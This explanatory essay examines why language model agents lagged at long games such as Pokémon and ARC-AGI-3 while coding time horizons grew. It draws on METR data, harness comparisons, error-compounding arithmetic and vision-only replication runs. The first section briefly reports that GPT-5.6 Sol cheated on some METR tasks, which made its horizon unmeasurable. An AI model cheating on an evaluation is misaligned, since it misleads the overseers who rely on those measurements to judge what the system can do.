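# Why long games have been harder for language models than other agent tasks

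## The gap and five explanations for it

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. A language model agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a programmer's computer, a web browser or a video game, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Researchers have tested artificial intelligence on games since the 1950s because games have fixed rules, clear results and human players for comparison. In the spring of 2026, the models that could finish a full working day's programming job still did badly at games that people learn in an afternoon.

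The programming side of that comparison rests mostly on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives software tasks to people and times them. By the account in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these are professionals with about five years of experience on average, who work as fast as they can. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the length of the task:

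$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people $t$ hours, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which $p$ is one half. It describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs.

In March 2026 METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. The horizon of its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. The new estimate was uncertain. It fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks whose text is public, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public optimisation problems. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave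 a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An early version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours in tests that same month, with an interval of 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. "A working day" is therefore a fair summary of coding agents' time horizon that spring, but the estimates are too uncertain to support a more exact one.

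The test was also running out of hard tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five tasks of 16 hours or more among the suite's 228. In June, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. That month, METR (2026) also ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found no upper limit to what the model could do.

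Models did much worse at games in those months. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and reported that people could solve all of them while the best models scored under 1%. In the public Pokémon runs that began in 2025, models often relied on custom software to get through a game made for children.

On ARC-AGI-3, most of the gap closed within eight months. In November 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with software adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% for the same model with the standard software. This difference is a good reason to read any game result together with its date, the model and the software around it.

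One weakness of the comparison is that "horizon" has two meanings. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that work at long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of successive decisions between its start and its completion. METR's time horizon instead measures a task by the hours it takes a person. METR notes that agents take fewer actions than people on the software tasks they complete, since they often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error. A programming task that takes a person twelve hours can therefore require fairly few decisions from an agent. Games seldom allow that saving, because the player has to see what a move did before choosing the next one.

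Even within software, human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The fact that people learn a game in an afternoon is therefore a poor guide to how hard it should be for a model, and some of the surprise at the gap comes from treating it as a good one.

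### How a language model agent plays a game

A model cannot press a button. Between it and the game sits a harness, the software that feeds the model observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory. One step of play goes like this:

1. The harness captures the state of the game, as a picture of the screen, as text, or both, and passes it to the model. This is the observation.
2. The model produces some reasoning in words: where the character stands, what the goal is, what might work.
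3. The model names an action, such as "up" or "play this card".
4. The harness carries out the action and the game changes.
5. The harness captures the new state and adds it to the record of everything so far, and the cycle begins again.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for agents of all kinds and points out that a failure can start at any stage and carry over into the next cycle. For example, a misread screen leads to a bad plan, which leads to a wasted move, and the record then contains all three mistakes.

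Length also begins to cause problems with the record, because a model can take only so much text and imagery into account at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each step adds 1,000 tokens of observation and reasoning, a window of one million tokens is full after 1,000 steps, and a game of 2,000 steps does not fit.

Harnesses deal with the overflow in two main ways. Compaction replaces the long history with a shorter summary, usually written by the model. Notes are text that the agent writes during play and can reread after the harness has cut the history. Both methods lose information. If an agent finds at step 300 that a door needs a key, and the summary leaves this out, the agent may return to the door at step 1,500 without knowing it has been there before. Notes can also preserve a wrong belief after the harness has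 cut the evidence that would have corrected it.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three properties that people often conflate when discussing agents: a long horizon belongs to the task, a long context window to the model, and long-term memory to the whole system. Each can occur without the others. A harness can get an agent through a long game with a small window by summarising heavily, and a model with a huge window may begin every new game with no memory of the last one. Their survey also reports a recurring finding that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish, so a game score measures the model and the harness together.

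### Five explanations and what each predicts

Perception in a game means turning the screen or text into a correct description of the game's state. Models may reason well enough but perceive poorly, for example by mistaking a wall for a path or miscounting squares. If so, a text version of the same game should remove the gap, and the errors in a picture version should already appear in the model's descriptions of the screen, before it plans anything.

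If limited memory explains the gap, the agent should play well until its history outgrows the context window, then get worse. Games short enough to fit in the window should show no gap. Better notes should help only in long games, and a text version of the game should help only if it makes the history shorter.

Exploration means choosing actions for the information they provide rather than for their immediate gain. A new game requires a lot of it, because the player has to build a world model, an account of how the environment responds to actions. A poor explorer settles on an early guess and never tries the move that would disprove it. If poor exploration explains the gap, the gap should disappear when the agent is given the rules. It should also be small in famous games, where the model can use memorised game knowledge (maps, walkthroughs and other facts from training) instead of exploring,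 and large in games that nobody had played before the test.

Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions caused a later success or failure. An agent may lose at step 900 because of a purchase at step 40. Failures of memory and credit assignment are easy to confuse because both make an agent repeat old mistakes, but an experiment can separate them by giving the agent a complete, readable record of its past games. If memory was the problem, the record should improve its play. If credit assignment was the problem, the agent should improve little from the record alone but a lot from a single remark naming the decisive mistake.

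The remaining explanation is that models may play badly simply because their developers trained them for other tasks. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, to reinforcement learning. If this explanation is right, the same model, with the same window and harness, should catch up after practising on games, especially on games similar to those it practised. It should still lag on unfamiliar kinds of games.

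This account is incomplete, because the result of a game is at least as easy to check as the result of a programming test. Either developers have trained models little on games, or the reward in a long game comes too late to teach them much. Chen and colleagues find support for the second possibility in research on long tasks generally. A single reward at the end becomes less informative as the task gets longer, so researchers build signals for individual steps. Credit assignment is therefore a problem both for the agent during a game and for the process that trained the model.

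Training also differs from the other four explanations because it may cause the weaknesses they describe. A model may see badly because nobody trained it to read game screens, or explore badly because its practice tasks all came with full instructions. Evidence for the training explanation can therefore be consistent with weak perception or weak exploration, but it counts against the idea that those weaknesses are built into language models and would persist under different training.

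Experiments rarely test one prediction at a time. The cleanest tool is an ablation, which removes one component to see how much it contributed, but the components of a game are hard to separate. For example, with a text version of a game, the model doesn't have to interpret images. The text also usually takes up less of the context window, which makes remembering easier, and its writer has already decided what on the screen is worth describing, which does some of the model's exploration for it. When a text version helps, easier perception is the most likely of several possible reasons.

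### What a long horizon does to small errors

There is also an argument that needs no particular weakness at all. Suppose that at every step an agent has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of making an error that loses the game. Its chance of surviving $n$ steps is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, an agent gets through 2,000 steps about 13.5% of the time. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01%, it gets through about 82% of the time. A test of single moves could not easily distinguish these two agents, since they are right 99.9% and 99.99% of the time. The chance of survival drops to one half at roughly $0.69/\varepsilon$ steps, which is about 690 steps for the weaker agent and 6,900 for the stronger. Modest gains in reliability can therefore produce sudden jumps in long games, which may be part of the reason scores moved so fast in 2026.

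The formula assumes that the chance of error is the same at every step and that every error is fatal. Neither assumption holds very well. METR reports results for GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of these tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined success, each attempt would have close to a 50% chance, and six attempts at a task would all succeed only about one time in 64. Whether GPT-5 failed depended much more on the particular task than on the number of steps where it could make an error.

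Errors that the agent can undo change the arithmetic more drastically. Let an error cost $r$ steps to notice and repair, and let errors during the repairs cost the same again. A game that needs $n$ good steps then takes on average

$$\frac{n}{1-\varepsilon r}$$

steps in total. Take an agent that errs at 1% of its steps. If every error were fatal, it would survive 2,000 steps about twice in a billion games. If each error costs ten steps to repair, the agent finishes in about 2,220 steps and hardly anyone notices the errors. At fifty steps per repair it needs 4,000. At a hundred it never finishes, because it makes new errors as fast as it mends the old ones. It does not lose either. It wanders, and an observer who sees it circling for days may conclude that it cannot plan, when the trouble is slow repair.

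Most long tasks mix recoverable and fatal errors. If one error in a hundred is fatal, an agent that errs at 1% of its steps has a 0.01% chance of a fatal error at each step and an 82% chance of surviving 2,000 steps. If one in ten is fatal, its chance of surviving falls to 13.5%. Survival therefore depends less on how often an agent errs than on how soon it notices and whether the environment lets it go back.

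Programming makes errors easy to detect and undo, since a failed test exposes them and the agent can restore an earlier version of the code. Games vary in how easily a player can recover. Losing a battle in Pokémon sets the player back some time and in-game money, while a defeat in the card game Slay the Spire ends the run. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on the time horizon, attributes the horizon's growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with stronger reasoning and tool use. That gives some reason to expect coding progress to carry over best to games where players can recover from mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without external feedback. Skill at correcting mistakes therefore helps an agent little when the environment doesn't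 reveal them.

### Where agents break outside games

Longer tasks are also harder for agents outside games. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) attributed the difficulty more to stringing actions together than to lacking the skill for any single step. Wang and colleagues measured this with tasks whose length they could control. They define a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent's wasted actions don't make a simple task count as long. They lengthened tasks in two ways, by inserting steps that no agent could skip and by joining several tasks into one. They ran agents in four settings (websites, an operating system, databases and a simulated robot) and collected more than 3,100 runs.

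Success fell in all four settings as the tasks grew longer, with a sharp drop at a point that varied widely between settings. Agents on websites failed after very little lengthening, and success on robot tasks also fell quickly, while agents working with databases and operating systems held up for longer. After the drop, the models scored almost equally badly in every setting except the robot one. A constant error rate cannot easily produce a curve that stays fairly level and then falls sharply, because under the survival formula success falls fastest at the start. More likely, errors become more frequent, or harder to undo, as a task goes on. Wang and colleagues similarly describe the drop as the region where recoverable local mistakes give way to failures that derail the whole attempt.

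They sorted the failed runs by cause into seven types, with a language model doing most of the labelling. The types are misreading a changed environment, misunderstanding the instruction, acting on a false assumption, planning badly, losing information that no longer fits in the context window, ignoring information that is still in it, and compounding earlier errors. Planning errors and the two kinds of forgetting made up a substantial share of the failures.

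The labels are somewhat uncertain. The labelling model agreed well with one human on 40 failed runs (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but two human experts agreed less with each other (0.61). The drop comes from experiments with GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, 2025 models that were well behind the best by the spring of 2026.

Only one of the two kinds of forgetting depends on the size of the context window, which matters for the memory explanation. In one example, an agent filters an online shop for new goods, browses for a long time, and then puts a refurbished item in the basket. The instruction was still in its context window, so a larger window would not have helped. An agent that starts to drift well before its history overflows the window may therefore still have a memory problem.

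Comparing the seven types with the five explanations shows which weaknesses are general and which games bring out. Perception and memory appear in both lists. Planning errors are one of the seven types but not one of the five explanations, since a bad plan can come from a misread screen, a forgotten constraint or a wrong world model. Exploration is one of the explanations but has no matching type. The closest is the false assumption, as when an agent invents a database column that it could have looked up. This is unsurprising, because models know thoroughly from training how websites and databases work, so agents using them seldom have to discover the rules. In a new game, discovery is the main task, so work outside games provides little evidence of how well models do it.

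By November 2026, the weak point of stronger models in METR's long tasks was less losing track of the task than choosing what to aim for when the environment gave no score. In METR's June 2026 tests, Claude Mythos 5 solved tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported METR's new round of measurements. In one task, models designed tests of AI systems for METR's staff to judge, and according to Newsroom America the staff found none of the designs useful.

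## Pokémon: reading the screen, help from software and remembered maps

Pokémon has the longest public record of language models playing a game. The player walks a character through towns, forests and caves seen from above, catches creatures and trains them for turn-based battles. Eight gym leaders each give a badge when they lose, and a cave called Victory Road then leads to the final battles. The game waits for the player's input, so slow thinking does little harm. A lost battle is only a setback, so an agent that repairs its errors faster than it makes new ones should nearly always finish. For most of 2025 Claude models did not finish, and the reasons relate to four of the five explanations.

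### The runs

The table lists the main runs. A step is one call to the model, in which it may press several buttons.

| Date | Model and game | Help from the harness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Game state from memory, path-finder, critic, notes | About 35,000 actions to reach the third gym's area |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | Much more, including map data | Finished in 106,505 steps and 813 hours |
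| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1, Crystal | Map that fills in during play, navigator, tailored prompts | Finished in 9,454 steps and 108 hours |
| From late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, Red | Similar to Claude 3.7's | Stuck in Victory Road |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Zoom and stored screenshots, no critic | Finished in about 112,000 steps |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Screenshots only | Finished |

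Claude played Pokémon on a public stream that David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, started in early 2025. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned two badges on its second attempt, and judges its play worse than a six-year-old's. Crossing a cave called Mt. Moon took 69 hours. According to *Research Notes*, an anonymous account from spring 2025, Claude believed there was a route around the cave and spent hours looking for it in a blank rock wall. Later, it entered Mt. Moon, got stuck and dug its way back to the start more than 100 times.

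The next four Claude models got stuck at the same point in the story, though they reached it faster. Julian Bradshaw published two accounts of what followed, both written mostly by a friend who had watched much of the stream. The first, *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (Bradshaw, 2025), reports that Opus 4.5 spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling the gym of Erika, the fourth leader. A small tree blocked the way in, and the model had a move that cuts such trees, but it tried to cut through the gym's roof instead. It gave up, did another part of the game, came back more than 13,000 steps later and found the tree almost at once.

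*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes the worse delays that followed. Opus 4.5 took about 50,000 steps to pick up a key it needed from the floor of an office building, because it had come to treat items on the floor as worthless. It took another 112,000 steps to get through a mansion with switch-operated barriers. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in 30,000 steps but then stayed there for months, until Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026.

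### What each layer of help replaces

An emulator, the program that imitates the console, holds the whole state of the game in memory, where a harness can read it. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) describes a harness that gives the model the player's exact coordinates, details of the player's creatures and map data with each screenshot, so the model doesn't have to work out where it is. In *Research Notes*, models without a line of text naming their location freely made one up, and even with it they sometimes argued that the text was wrong.

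A model that knows its position may still not know which squares it can walk on, so many harnesses colour the screenshot, with blocked squares in red and open ones in cyan. Without this overlay, all three models in *Research Notes* (Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3) spent long periods walking into walls, and with it they still sometimes mistook open ground for a building. The overlay handles part of perception for the model. A path-finder goes further, since the model only names a square and the software walks there, which hides poor spatial reasoning. Claude 3.7 could not use its path-finder properly until the harness wrote coordinates on the screenshot, because it could not tell which square was which.

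A map that fills in as the agent explores replaces memory of places and can also help with exploration. GPT-5.1's harness included prompts to uncover an area before doing much else. According to Bradshaw (2025), the map and prompts together bypassed many weaknesses of vision and spatial reasoning. At 108 hours, GPT-5.1 was only about three times slower than a person.

The critic is a second model call that reviews recent play and offers hints, to make up for the agent's failure to notice when it is stuck. It sometimes accepted and repeated the main model's false beliefs, but *Research Notes* found that it helped more than it hurt. In the harness described by *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* (2025), the critic's instructions ranked sources of information by reliability and told it to mostly distrust the model's vision.

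Notes and summaries serve as the model's memory. They are the hardest kind of help to remove because no context window available to these models could hold a whole playthrough. Even harnesses that their builders call minimal usually keep them.

A finished game is therefore a result for a model and a harness together. Gemini's win in May 2025, while Claude was still stuck, does not by itself show that Gemini was the better model. *Research Notes* ran the two on nearly the same harness, changing only the input format to suit each, and found no convincing evidence that Gemini was meaningfully better. The one advantage that stood out was that Gemini might recognise a tree that Claude could not. Gemini's developer also improved the harness during the first run, so the help was partly fitted to the places where the model had already failed. Gemini has since finished with progressively weaker harnesses,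 including one in early 2026 that Bradshaw (2026) considers comparable to Claude's, although Gemini could still write its own path-finding code.

Comparisons between Claude models have the same problem on a smaller scale. Hershey removed the critic and some visual hints over time, and added a zoom tool and stored screenshots for Opus 4.7. That model could also queue more button presses in a step than its predecessors, so comparing step counts favors it. A commenter on Bradshaw's post suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Nobody has run the older models with the newer harness, because a full game takes too much time and money.

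The Jev run of September 2026 used about as much outside help as a run can. Jev is a decision model, which picks from a list of options and gives odds for each, rather than a language model. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reported that it finished the game in under a week, with Claude Opus 5 coaching it through dead ends. Mathiesen, the developer, jokes in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The route guide handled exploration and a path-finder handled walking, so Jev only had to make a series of short choices. When it had to choose single buttons, it could not leave the first town. Its win is weak evidence of the ability to play Pokémon Red, though it is good evidence that someone can break the game into easy decisions.

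### Seeing a thing and looking for it

The Claude runs at first seem to be strong evidence that poor vision held the models back. The harness changed little for long stretches, and progress came mostly when vision improved. Claude 3.7 could not tell a cuttable tree from an ordinary one. Opus 4.5 recognised doors and important buildings as soon as they appeared. Opus 4.7 could make out the floor switches in Victory Road that the player has to push boulders onto, and it finished the game. Bradshaw (2026) considers the vision improvement the one that mattered, and notes that the model did not need the new zoom tool to see the switches.

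Opus 4.5's mistakes seem to have depended on what it was looking for, which poor vision alone would not explain. At Erika's gym, it walked past the tree while looking for an open path, then noticed the same tree minutes later on its way back, after it had given up on finding a path. In another maze, it visited one spot dozens of times but noticed the two arrow tiles to the left fewer than five times, because it believed its goal was on the right. It could usually tell those tiles from the green boxes nearby and began to confuse them only when it was close to the goal.

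Viewers disagreed about the switches too. Bradshaw (2026) says Opus 4.6 could not see them. A commenter who had watched the run replied that the model often described the tile as different from the others, and even suggested that it might be a switch, but then dismissed it as decoration or mistook it for an item. On that account, the model failed at exploration, because it did not try the one odd-looking tile in a room where it needed a switch. The same commenter recalled that the model had once written down what a switch looked like, used the note to solve later puzzles, and then deleted it while tidying its files.

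Both accounts can be partly right, since a model that sees the screen poorly has more reason to doubt an odd tile. But "it could not see the switch" covers at least two faults, and better vision would fix only one of them. Opus 4.7 also had some luck in the last run, because it never had a creature that could dig out of the cave, and earlier models had lost a great deal of progress by escaping that way. Another viewer doubted that this decided the outcome.

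### Fable 5 from screenshots alone

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Pokémon Red, using only raw screenshots and a minimal harness. The model had no map, navigation aid or game state read from memory. We would expect this result if the earlier help had mostly made up for poor vision. But the announcement leaves out the step count, the cost, the number of attempts and what the minimal harness included.

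In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), Qingze Hu, a blogger who had built Pokémon harnesses before, tried to check the claim. Hu first looked at nine open-source harnesses and found the label "vision-only" used loosely. Some harnesses that supposedly showed only the screen also pasted in coordinates from the game's memory, and in one the screenshot never reached the model. Only one of the nine showed the model nothing but screenshots, and it kept no memory and stopped after 100 turns.

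Hu's own harness was about 800 lines of code. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot, its own notes and the recent conversation. It could press buttons or rewrite the notes. After every 20 turns, the harness prompted it for a summary and discarded the full history, including images. A check in the code stopped the run if anything other than the screenshot and the notes entered a turn's message. The model was instructed not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon games. The copy of FireRed was a Chinese fan translation that Hu happened to own.

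In the run on 13 July 2026, Fable 5 completed its first errand by turn 278 and won the first badge at turn 1,785, at a cost of $65.40. When it reached the limit of 2,000 turns, it was on the way to Mt. Moon and the run had cost $73.50. Some of its play was skilful. Early on it bumped into a ledge, found the gap, wrote down that ledges can only be crossed downwards, and did not get stuck on one again. But it also re-tested walls it should have remembered.

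This confirms that a very thin harness is enough for the first of eight badges. Extrapolating from there to the whole game is less reliable than it looks. Hu estimated that it would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a low four-figure sum, partly because the run had advanced the in-game clock by 19 minutes out of a typical 25 hours. Scaling by that ratio gives about 158,000 turns and $5,800, while Hu's later estimate, that the run covered about a tenth of the main story, gives 20,000 turns and $735. The 19 minutes are also hard to reconcile with a game that supposedly never paused during a session of nearly seven hours. None of this casts doubt on Anthropic's claim, but the replication provides little evidence of how hard the rest of the game was.

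### What the model had already read

Hu read the model's reasoning while preparing the logs for publication. At turn 78, just after Fable 5 had picked its first creature, its notes described the next part of the plot. The rival would choose Charmander and start a fight, and the player should then go north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" at the shop and bring it back to Professor Oak in exchange for a Pokédex. The game did not mention the parcel until turn 219. The notes also gave place names in English, although the screen showed them in Chinese. On Route 3 the model recognised a minor opponent by his opening line and tried to recall which creatures he had.

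One run is enough to show that telling a model to ignore remembered knowledge does not always work. Fable 5 named an item that the game had not yet shown, so the name must have come from training. Hu argues that no instruction could keep remembered knowledge out, because even recognising a dialogue box draws on what a model has learned. Fable 5 did follow the instruction in one sense, since it waited for the screen to confirm the rival's choice before going on.

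It is harder to tell how much the knowledge helped. Remembered guides can't explain why newer models do so much better than older ones, because every model in the table above had read about Pokémon. Claude 3.7 had read the guides and still spent 69 hours in Mt. Moon. Remembered guides may explain why one model does better in a famous game than in an obscure one, and they can skew comparisons between models of the same age. Bradshaw (2026) attributes much of the first Gemini run's lead over Claude to Gemini remembering that the way out of one city was behind a cuttable tree on the east side.

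Remembered details from later Pokémon games can also mislead models. In those games, healing centres have red roofs and shops have blue ones, and every model in Bradshaw's account at first mistook the blue-roofed centre in Cerulean City for a shop.

Hu's first comparison was Pokémon Crystal, again in Chinese and with the same harness and model. Fable 5 never got past Route 29, an early stretch of road, in 763 turns that included three replays from the beginning. It had correctly worked out that ledges can only be crossed in one direction, and it kept a record of the gaps it had tried. Hu concluded that vision could not explain the difference, and that the model remembered FireRed's plot in far more detail than Crystal's.

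That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Crystal is a Game Boy Color game, with a smaller and coarser picture than FireRed's on the Game Boy Advance, so the model did not face the same visual task. It knew its destination and which way to go, but got stuck because it could not find a gap in a line of ledges. Detailed knowledge of the plot would not obviously have helped with that. The failure on Route 29 looks at least as much like a failure of spatial perception as a lack of memory. The Crystal session was also less than half as long as the FireRed run, because the money ran out.

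The model also seemed to know Pokémon Sapphire, and its result there was closer to its result in FireRed. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) reports that Fable 5 won the first badge on 7 August 2026, at about turn 1,110. Again the model described the coming story in its notes, including a robbery it would have to deal with and the boat trip after it. Throughout the notes, it called the game Ruby, which is Sapphire's sister version. Hu credits the faster badge to two changes in the harness, freer notes and no advice to keep button sequences short, but this is a guess because the game had changed as well.

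### The test on an unfamiliar game

At the end of the FireRed article, Hu promised a test on a map the model could not have memorised. *The Brave Wanderer* (Hu, 2026) reports the first attempt, about a month after the FireRed run. The game was a Chinese translation of a fan-made Spanish game in which the player joins Team Rocket, the villains of the original. The harness and turn limit were the same, apart from any changes Hu had carried over since July.

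| In 2,000 turns | FireRed | Team Rocket fan game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge, then on to Route 3 | Middle of the first mission |
| Human playing time for the same progress | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Text the model produced | 513,000 tokens | 921,000 tokens |
| Times its text contained "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated dialogues | 6 | 34 |
| Updates to its notes | 68 | 66 |

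Fable 5 learned the menus and the battle system and won a rematch against an opponent who had beaten it, but it had trouble finding its way. At turn 456 it stood in front of a healing centre, noticed that the building looked like one, and walked on. At turn 1,570 a side quest sent it to that centre, and it wrote down the location and went back to its starting base. Near the end of the run it was still guessing in its notes where the town might be.

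The result fits the prediction that models that explore poorly do well in famous games and badly in new ones. It also suggests why remembered guides can hide weak navigation, since a player who knows that the next stop is north needs a much less accurate map than one who has to search.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Hu points out that the fan game begins in a warehouse maze much harder than FireRed's opening village, so part of the threefold gap in progress comes from the game itself. The model also had some relevant knowledge, because the warehouse comes from FireRed and the model remembered that the original had doors with passwords. Hu took the fan game's length from written material online, so the game's absence from the training data is an assumption. A cleaner test, which Hu named as the next experiment, would be FireRed with its map rearranged, so that the graphics and rules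 stay the same but the remembered geography is wrong. Until someone runs it, "about a third of the progress" is a rough figure for one model in one pair of games.

It is also unclear where the models' knowledge came from. The internet is full of Pokémon guides, and Hu found no evidence that Anthropic trained its models specifically on the game. But researchers have built a competition around the series, the PokéAgent Challenge, which could give developers a reason to train for it.

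### How the models kept notes

Notes are the only help that the simplest harnesses still provide, and the Claude models have become much better at writing them. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town and had written 31 files. It had recorded what characters said rather than what mattered, and two of the files were near-duplicates about caterpillar creatures. Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 files sorted into folders, including one of lessons from its own failures. Those lessons included a warning to knock out a certain opponent before it could put the player's creature to sleep, and a record of a wall that the model had tested along its whole length and found solid.

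The comparison shows a real change in what the models wrote down, but not that the notes led to the badges, because Opus 4.6 also had better vision and reasoning, and Anthropic picked the examples. Anthropic's post has better evidence from a web-search test called BrowseComp-Plus, where giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder for notes raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%. That test isolates the effect of the folder because the model stayed the same, though the tasks are shorter. Anthropic also reported that notes helped Fable 5 more than Opus 4.8 in the card game Slay the Spire.

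Models' own notes have repeatedly hurt their play in Pokémon. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* reports that Claude 3.7 deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon because it wrongly believed it was through the cave. It also noted that it should press "up" to board a ship, because a character had told it to walk up the gangplank, but the correct button was "down". In one of Hu's early tests, a small model noted that no direction of movement worked and trusted that note over the screen for more than 1,800 turns. Hu then added an instruction to treat notes as guesses. Bradshaw (2025) found that with Opus 4.5 a single false note could ruin days of play, while a good one let the model repeat a route almost as a person would.

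*Research Notes* identifies a subtler fault. A model that sees only its recent history has no record of how long a puzzle took, so it may never write down the solution that took the most effort to find. This is a small failure of credit assignment, because the agent has lost the history that would mark the discovery as valuable.

By August 2026 Fable 5 had largely solved the problem of what to write in its notes. When Hu stopped prescribing the notebook's contents for the Sapphire run, the average version of the notebook was about 35% longer, and the additions were useful: battle plans, the positions of moves in the menu, a list of finished tasks and a small map of the town. In the Team Rocket game the model updated its notes as often as in FireRed, recorded dead ends, and invented a shorthand for drawing maps in text. But the same notebook listed the healing centre as the destination without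 a usable record of where the building was.

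## Tests that take away pictures, forgetting or time pressure

In the Pokémon runs, the model, the game and the harness usually changed together, so nobody could tell how much each weakness affected the results. Researchers have also built smaller tests that change only one condition. They turn the screen into text, keep the whole history, stop the clock or reveal the rules, and measure how much the score changes. Most of these tests used models from 2025 or early 2026, so the gap between two conditions is more informative than either score.

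### When the board arrives as text

In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), Lanxiang Hu, Mingjia Huo and colleagues tested 13 models on six well-known games. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Tetris, Candy Crush and the number puzzle 2048 are also played on a grid. Super Mario Bros. is a running and jumping game, and Ace Attorney is a courtroom story told mostly through dialogue. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, was the strongest model tested.

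The harness has a perception aid and a memory aid, which researchers can switch on separately. For the grid games, the perception aid replaces the picture with a list of objects and coordinates, such as "Wall at (4,5)", taken directly from the game's data. For Mario and Ace Attorney, o3 describes what is on the screen. The memory aid keeps a record of recent moves and adds short lessons, also written by o3, about what went wrong.

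Without aids, the models did so badly that their scores barely distinguished them. About 40% of the runs did no better than random moves, and seven of the ten models that could accept images scored zero on Sokoban. With both aids on, 87% of runs beat random play. The table shows the average gain across those ten models, in each game's own points. The last column is the probability of a gain at least that large if the aids had no effect.

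| Game | Score of random play | Average gain from both aids | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0 | +2.0 | 0.014 |
| Tetris | 10.2 | +5.6 | 0.049 |
| 2048 | 100.4 | +17.8 | 0.042 |
| Candy Crush | 116.5 | +217.5 | 0.002 |
| Ace Attorney | 0 | +3.2 | 0.043 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 987 | +289.1 | 0.18 |

Mario is the only game without a reliable gain. It is also one of the two games where the perception aid relied on another model to read the screen. Luck affects Mario scores a great deal too, since the score from random play varied by more than 400 points.

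The researchers tested the two aids separately only on Sokoban and 2048, with six models and three runs per condition.

| Model | Sokoban: no aid | Memory | Perception | Both | 2048: no aid | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
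| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

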